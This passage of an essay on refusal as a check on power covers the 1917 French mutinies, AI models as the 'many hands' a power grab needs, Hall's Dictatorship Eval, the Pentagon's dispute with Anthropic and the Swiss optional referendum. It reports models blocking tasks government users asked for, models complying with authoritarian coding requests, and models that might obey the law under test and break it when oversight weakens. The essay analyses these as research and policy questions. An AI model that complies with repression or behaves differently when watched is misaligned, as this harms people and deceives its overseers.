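The French suspended Nivelle's offensive on 9 May, before most of the refusals, so the mutinies did not stop it. They probably did more to rule out another one. Pétain was a cautious general and might have waited for the Americans anyway, but the changes to leave and food closely matched the mutineers' demands.

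Pétain had to make concessions because nobody could replace the infantry. Cavalry and heavy artillery units stayed loyal and helped to round up deserters, but they could not hold the whole front. Russian troops serving in France also mutinied that spring, but France could manage without some 10,000 Russians. In September loyal Russian troops surrounded one brigade and shelled its camp, killing eight men, and the army sent most of the Russians to labour battalions.

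The government hid the mutinies from the public and the Germans, and the full extent of the mutinies became known only in 1967. Commanders learned from them how bad morale was, but civilians could not see how many soldiers were discontented.

Officials can also refuse orders. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Many civil servants would not take his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. But the army's leaders had also refused to defend the elected government against the rebels, so refusal protects a democracy only when enough of the people refusing support it.

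### Models as some of the "many hands"

If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, nobody would be left to refuse unless the systems could. Anthropic has tried to give its models this role in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith argue that illegitimate power grabs have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. They want Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

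They suggest three tests of legitimacy: whether someone is gaining power by fair methods, whether elections, courts or the press can still check that power, and whether it is done openly. They forbid any help with the most extreme and flagrant power grabs and leave other cases to the model's judgement.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline openly, like a "conscientious objector", but it must not lie, secretly withhold effort or resist retraining. When Soviet farmers secretly withheld effort, Stalin called it sabotage, so an open refusal is at least easier to interpret. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

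O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes work such as government should refuse to break the law, especially core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call an agent that is loyal only to its boss an "AI henchman". Human officials who break the law risk prison or a lawsuit, but an AI henchman would risk neither, so it would have little reason to obey the law except to keep its boss out of trouble.

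O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an American prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI warden deceived the medical staff in the same way, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person and the state may be immune. They would therefore bar AI agents from certain government roles unless the agents demonstrably follow the law. They are sceptical of banning AI from government altogether, partly because it could improve public services and partly because rival states would use it.

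AI that follows the law might stop a leader who breaks it, but it gives no warning that a lawful policy is failing. Nivelle's orders in 1917 were lawful and the French mutineers were breaking the law, so an army of law-following machines would have kept attacking. British courts were also applying the law when they pursued people for unpaid poll tax, and Stalin's government wrote its own law on stolen grain.

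Askell and Carlsmith's standard is broader, since they allow that existing laws may fail to prevent abuses of power. But a commander who wastes soldiers' lives is not seizing power. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to weigh harm in general, but a model would have to judge the harm from whatever information its users gave it.

### Whether models refuse in practice

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods, including mass surveillance and disinformation. Other AI models graded the answers. When Hall asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Euphemistic wording made all five more compliant.

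In the hardest test, Hall asked for routine changes to programs whose files clearly showed an authoritarian purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Opus 4.6 added logging to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics, but in a rare exception it declined to improve code for targeting dissidents.

Newer models have replaced these and may notice more. But most of the work of repression is routine, and a government could divide it so that no single request revealed its purpose. Human clerks face the same problem, and many have stamped terrible documents without asking questions. Clerks also talk to each other and read newspapers, though, so they have other ways to find out what the documents are for.

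Tests may also overstate how reliably a model refuses. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) doubts that developers can durably build legal compliance into a model, because the model might follow the law during testing and break it when oversight weakens.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has already punished a developer for limiting how the government could use its model. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, on terms that ruled out using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude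 Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. It also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

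Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was basing its case on distrust of the company.

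In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users asked for. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

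The dispute was mainly about the company's contract, though the majority also cited the model's own refusals. The department knew exactly what Anthropic objected to and responded by getting rid of Claude. It had to allow up to six months for the change, though, and required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude in the meantime. A supplier has some leverage when replacing it takes months. But a government with several suppliers can resist that pressure, and Hall's results suggest that some models would comply more readily than others.

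### What a machine's refusal reveals

A French infantryman who refused to attack knew what the last attack had been like, so his refusal was evidence about that attack. When an AI model refuses, its refusal is evidence of the rules its designers trained into it and the wording of the request. Its answer would not depend on whether the troops had eaten that week unless someone gave it that information.

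Copies of a model also follow the same rules. In a hypothetical example, a government gives three orders to 1,000 officials, and then to 1,000 copies of a model that refuses only flagrant abuses.

| Order | Officials who refuse | Copies that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a harsh but lawful tax | 20 | 0 |
| Evict families who cannot pay it | 150 | 0 |
| Fire on a peaceful crowd | 600 | 1,000 |

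The machines are the better safeguard against the worst order, because 400 officials would have obeyed it. But they give the government no earlier warning, whereas the jump from 20 refusals to 150 among officials is a sign of trouble well before anyone is shot. Real copies would behave slightly less uniformly, since they receive different requests and their answers vary by chance, but 1,000 refusals from copies are still much weaker evidence than 1,000 refusals from people. If the designers set the wrong threshold for refusing, nearly every copy would make the same mistake. Askell and Carlsmith give the risk of repeated errors as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement.

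The owner of an AI system can also retrain it to stop refusing. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to resist legitimate retraining, because its training may have gone wrong and people need to be able to correct it. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty model, but it means that a refusal lasts only as long as the people in charge allow. Askell and Carlsmith make an exception if someone steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official decision-making. A government that changed the law to require retraining would not obviously fall under that exception, and a government that ran its own copy of a publicly available model could train out the refusals itself.

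Pétain could have a few dozen mutineers shot, but he had to make concessions to the rest. The owner of a model that refuses orders can retrain it without making any. The engineers who do the retraining could refuse or tell a journalist, but there would be far fewer of them than there were soldiers in the French army, so they would be easier to replace or to choose for their loyalty.

### The objection that companies would veto governments

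Hall quotes Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The appeals court's majority likewise held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary of war. Voters have no say over who writes a model's rules, though they can remove a president.

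Legal scholars have raised related objections. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that society reserves conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. An essay in Lawfare argues that a constitution is supposed to protect people by limiting their rulers, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. The French soldiers were not elected either, but they came from every part of the country and risked their lives by refusing orders, whereas a company's staff are a much narrower group and risk losing a contract at most.

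One reply is that refusal is weaker than a veto. A department that Claude turns down can assign the task to a person or buy another model. Many armies also require soldiers to disobey plainly illegal orders, and few people would call that a veto. O'Keefe and colleagues offer another reply. The rules in their proposal come from legislatures and courts, which they argue makes following the law more legitimate than following values that developers choose. By that standard, the Pentagon would have had the stronger argument in its dispute with Anthropic wherever the uses it wanted were lawful.

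The problem with the first reply is that a government planning a coup could also switch to another company's model. If every capable model refused, the check would work, but a few companies would then hold a veto. Whether that is acceptable depends on how narrow the rules are. A ban on helping to shoot peaceful protesters or cancel elections would seldom obstruct a lawful government, so every company could adopt it with little harm to democracy. If the rules instead banned helping with harmful policies, the companies would be deciding disputes about tax or immigration.

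Refusals would also be more useful as a warning if other people could see them. At present, when a model declines an official's request, the official can reword it and tell nobody. A legislature could require agencies to record refusals and have an independent body publish their number and the kinds of request that caused them. A sudden rise would alert the public that officials were asking for things the rules forbid.

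## The Swiss optional referendum: a way to stop a law without stopping work

Companies decide which orders their AI models will refuse, but Swiss citizens can reject a federal law themselves, without striking or breaking any rule. Under the optional referendum, which dates from 1874, a new law goes to a national vote if 50,000 citizens sign against it within 100 days of its official publication. The law then normally takes effect only if most of those voting approve it. Constitutional amendments always go to a national vote.

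### From signature to vote

Anyone can start a referendum, including a party, a trade union or a group of students. The organisers collect signatures on paper lists and send them to the signers' home municipalities, where officials check that each signer can vote there and has signed only once. The organisers then take the lists to the Federal Chancellery, which checks them again. If at least 50,000 signatures are valid, the government sets a date for the vote and must announce it at least four months ahead, according to ch.ch's *How is a referendum launched?* Any eight of the 26 cantons can also demand a vote. There is no minimum turnout.

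In autumn 2026, opponents of two laws, one on minimum wages and one on nuclear power, easily passed the signature threshold. Urech (2026) reports in *Gemeinden geschont* that the anti-nuclear campaign collected 131,793 signatures, of which the Chancellery counted just under 80,000 as valid. Municipalities usually reject fewer than 1% of the signatures they check, but the campaign never sent them the rest, partly because checking takes their staff a lot of time and several other campaigns were collecting signatures that summer.

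Signing takes about a minute, so one signature shows little more than a name on a petition does. The organisers do most of the work. If a collector gets ten signatures an hour, which is only a guess, 50,000 signatures take 5,000 hours, or 50 hours a day for 100 days. A law that annoys people only slightly is unlikely to motivate that much effort. Nobody has to give up wages, so pensioners can take part as easily as dockers. The vote then shows how many voters agree with the organisers.

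Opponents of the British poll tax could withhold payment only after the bills arrived, but under a system like Switzerland's they could have campaigned to force a vote before then. However, according to a Council of Europe advisory body quoted in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*, voters are more willing to reject a law that is not yet in force than one they have seen applied. The vote therefore measures what people expect from a law, and their expectations may be wrong.

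### How often voters stop a law

Between 1874 and mid-2019 parliament passed 3,012 bills that were open to an optional referendum. Opponents gathered enough signatures against 190 of them, or 6.3%. By mid-2019 voters had decided 188 of these and rejected 80, or 43% of those put to a vote but only 2.7% of all the bills. By March 2024 there had been 209 votes, and voters had accepted the law in 58% of them, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024).

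Challenges have become more common. The figures below come from the parliamentary services, in Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024).

| Term of parliament | Acts open to an optional referendum | Put to a vote | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2011 | 241 | 7 (2.9%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| 2011 to 2015 | 247 | 12 (4.9%) | 2 (0.8%) |
| 2015 to 2019 | 204 | 12 (5.9%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| 2019 to 2023 | 244 | 21 (8.6%) | 8 (3.3%) |

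Three of the 21 votes in the last term were about the Covid-19 law, which parliament had brought into force at once under a special procedure that allows a vote only afterwards. Opponents of the restrictions also marched through Swiss cities, often in large numbers, but about 60% of voters upheld the law each time. The protesters and everyone else learned from the results that the law's opponents were a minority. In China, without such a vote, nobody could say how many people agreed with the crowds who held up blank paper.

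### Neidhart's argument

The Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the referendum has most of its effect before anyone signs a petition. The people who draft a law ask its likely opponents what they would accept, because a defeat would waste years of work.

Linder and Mueller (2021), in *Consensus Democracy*, describe how the Swiss government prepares a bill. It often appoints a committee of experts, many of whom represent groups the law would affect. A ministry writes a draft and sends it to the cantons, the parties and the main associations, which say under what conditions they would support or fight it. The ministry then tries to keep only the parts that have enough support, and parliament receives the bill with a record of who objected to what.

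In an invented example, the government values its preferred version of a law at 100 and a compromise that nobody would challenge at 75. It thinks there is a 70% chance that opponents will force a vote on the preferred version, and a 43% chance that they would win that vote. The preferred version therefore has about a 70% chance of surviving and is worth only about 70, so the government chooses the compromise. If it did this with every law, there would never be a referendum, although the possibility of one would have shaped every law.

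So the low rate of challenges cannot prove Neidhart right. Most laws may be uncontroversial, or signatures may be hard to collect. Swiss history provides better evidence. After 1874 the Catholic-Conservative minority used referendums to defeat one Radical project after another. The Radicals held every seat in the government until 1891, when they gave the Catholics one, although they still had a large majority in parliament and no election had forced them to. Linder and Mueller see the referendum as the most important cause of Switzerland's habit of sharing power, ahead of federalism and proportional elections.

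Researchers have also tested whether such votes bring policy closer to public opinion. Lucas Leemann and Fabio Wasserfallen compared Swiss cantons, which differ in how easily citizens can force a vote. They found that direct democracy brought policy closer to what the majority wanted, mainly where politicians' views were far from the public's. John Matsusaka studied ten issues in the American states and found that policy matched majority opinion only 59% of the time, but more often in states where citizens can put their own proposals to a vote. An earlier American comparison by Edward Lascher and colleagues found no such effect. On balance, the evidence favours a modest effect, but most of the American research concerns citizens' own proposals rather than their power to block laws.

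### Who can afford the signatures

In 1874 opponents needed 30,000 signatures, almost 5% of the men entitled to vote. Parliament and voters raised the number to 50,000 in 1977, but that is now only about 0.9% of the electorate. A well-funded group can hire a company to collect them. At an assumed 5 francs each, 50,000 signatures would cost 250,000 francs, much less than an unwelcome law might cost a large industry. Linder and Mueller note that a credible threat to call a referendum gives such groups extra influence over draft laws, while consumer and environmental organisations struggle to make comparable threats.

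Small groups sometimes succeed. In 1969, students at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology forced a vote on a new law about their university and won.

Average turnout in the five years to 2024 was 49.7%, so about a quarter of the electorate can defeat a law. Older and better-educated people vote more often, so their preferences count for more. More than a quarter of the people who live in Switzerland are foreign citizens, who can't sign referendum petitions or vote on federal laws even though they work and pay taxes there.

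Some of the signatures may also be fake. In September 2024 the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* reported that commercial collectors had forged signatures on a large scale. The known cases concern popular initiatives, which propose constitutional changes and need 100,000 signatures in 18 months, but the same kind of company collects for referendums. In January 2025 the Chancellery filed its third criminal complaint, over about 21,000 signatures for five initiatives, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures*. Swissinfo later put the total since 2022 at around 30,000, linked to some twenty initiatives. It also reports that some firms allegedly collected signatures nobody had ordered and then pressed campaigns to take them.

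The Chancellery said in 2024 that it had no evidence that forgeries had brought any initiative to a vote. *Signature fraud shocks Switzerland* (Rutz, 2025) concludes that some votes should never have taken place. The known forgeries average about 1,500 per initiative, or 1.5% of the signatures required, which would matter only in a close case. But these are only the forgeries that somebody noticed. Municipalities check whether the signer exists and is eligible to vote, so a forgery that uses a real voter's details will often pass.

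Since then the authorities have tightened the rules on which signatures count, and the government says forgery has become harder. But Bernet (2026) reports in *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»* that, according to a foundation that promotes direct democracy, officials rejected about 10,000 signatures in a year that they would once have accepted. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament declined to ban paid signature collection, as Kleinschmidt (2026) reports in *Sammeln von Unterschriften gegen Geld bleibt zulässig*.

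### When signing takes no effort

AI could make it easier both to forge signatures and to collect genuine ones. A forger could use a pen plotter and a leaked list of addresses to fill thousands of lines in different handwriting. An honest campaign could use AI to find the people most likely to object to a law and write to each of them personally.

Forged signatures do less damage here than fake respondents do in a poll, because they can force a vote but cannot decide it. They can still delay laws and overload voters. In its last full term, parliament passed about 61 acts a year that were open to a referendum. If opponents challenged all of them, voters would face about 15 questions on each of the year's four voting Sundays, on top of constitutional amendments, and few would study them all. Interest groups could also use a referendum just to delay a law. Parliament could require more signatures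 in response, but this would hurt volunteers more than companies.

Electronic collection would make forgery much harder if each signer had to prove who they were. The canton of St. Gallen began the first Swiss trial on 1 September 2026, for cantonal initiatives and referendums only (Maron, 2026, *St. Gallen startet Pilotversuch mit E-Collecting*). Voters can sign by logging in to a platform that a company built for the canton.

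Switzerland has held two referendums on the national electronic identity that could support such a system. In 2021, 64% of voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued it. Surveys after the vote showed that many people objected to the companies' role, so the government drafted a new law that made the state the issuer. Opponents forced a referendum on that law too, and it passed in September 2025 with 50.4% of the vote.

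Identity checks ensure that each signature belongs to one real voter, but they do not restore the effort of signing. A voter might let an AI assistant sign every referendum that fits their opinions, and 50,000 signatures would then be weak evidence of how much anyone cared. Austria gives some idea of what to expect. It had about 40 national petitions in the half century before it introduced online signing in 2018, and at least as many within about six years afterwards, though generous refunds to successful organisers also encouraged petitions. Parliament could raise the threshold, or require people to confirm a signature in person or after a week's delay. All these rules would deter some people who care, especially those who find travelling difficult.

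Electronic signing also creates a searchable record of who opposed the government. In Venezuela, more than three million people signed a petition for a 2004 vote on removing President Hugo Chávez, and their names became public. Economists later matched the list with household surveys and found that the earnings of identified opponents fell by about 5% compared with others. As with surveys, a trusted independent body could check identities without passing on the names.

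### Would the veto last?

A referendum binds a government only if other people enforce the result. Somebody has to count the signatures, set the date and publish the true total, and officials have to stop applying a law that voters reject. The Swiss supreme court cannot strike down a federal law, so enforcement relies heavily on parliament, the government and the cantons, which carry out much of federal policy.

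The Swiss government once bypassed the referendum for more than a decade. In the 1930s, challenges from all sides blocked legislation during the economic crisis, and parliament began to declare laws urgent, which exempted them from referendums. During the Second World War the government issued some 1,800 emergency ordinances that nobody could put to a vote. Neither practice ended entirely with the war. In 1949 citizens ended the exemption for long-lasting urgent laws by passing an initiative, which the government opposed, with only 50.7% of the vote. Today an urgent law meant to last more than a year lapses after one year if voters reject it. Citizens still cannot call a vote on ordinances or on urgent laws that last a year or less.

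The government obeyed a very narrow defeat in 1949, which suggests that formal rights can constrain a government on their own. But it also depended on its citizens for taxes and nearly all its soldiers, so nobody can tell how much that dependence contributed. It had depended on them even more during the war, when it was bypassing the referendum, so the dependence did not protect the right then.

Elsewhere, governments have obstructed similar rights more crudely. In February 2016, a group of men at Hungary's election office stopped an opposition politician from filing a referendum question about the ban on Sunday shopping. The supreme court later ruled for the politician, and the government repealed the ban within days instead of facing the vote. In Venezuela that October, courts in several states found fraud in an early round of signatures for a recall vote on President Nicolás Maduro, and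 the electoral authority halted the campaign. Whoever checks signatures for fraud can use the checks to prevent a vote. The right survived in Hungary because judges upheld it and the government obeyed them.

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power after nobody needs their work. In March 2024, 58% of Swiss voters approved a 13th monthly pension payment each year, against the government's advice, and the government accepted the result. But pensioners vote alongside millions of workers, many of whom expect to draw the same pension. If nobody's work were needed, pensioners could not rely on workers to defend their vote.

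Swiss voters also control part of the government's income. The constitution allows the federal government to levy its two main taxes, one on income and profits and one on sales, only until 2035, and voters would have to approve an extension. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies would still need voters' consent to keep doing so, but one that owned the AI systems could fund itself from their earnings without that consent, as the Gulf monarchies do with oil.

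By rejecting a harmful law in a referendum, voters could also stop AI systems that follow the law from enforcing it. Checking whether a law passed a vote is easier than judging whether an official is abusing power. However, the systems would need to know the true result, and a government could give them a false one. Swiss municipalities currently count their own ballots and publish the totals, so a government would need many people's help to falsify the national result without contradicting the local figures. Citizens would lose that protection if the government's machines also counted the votes.
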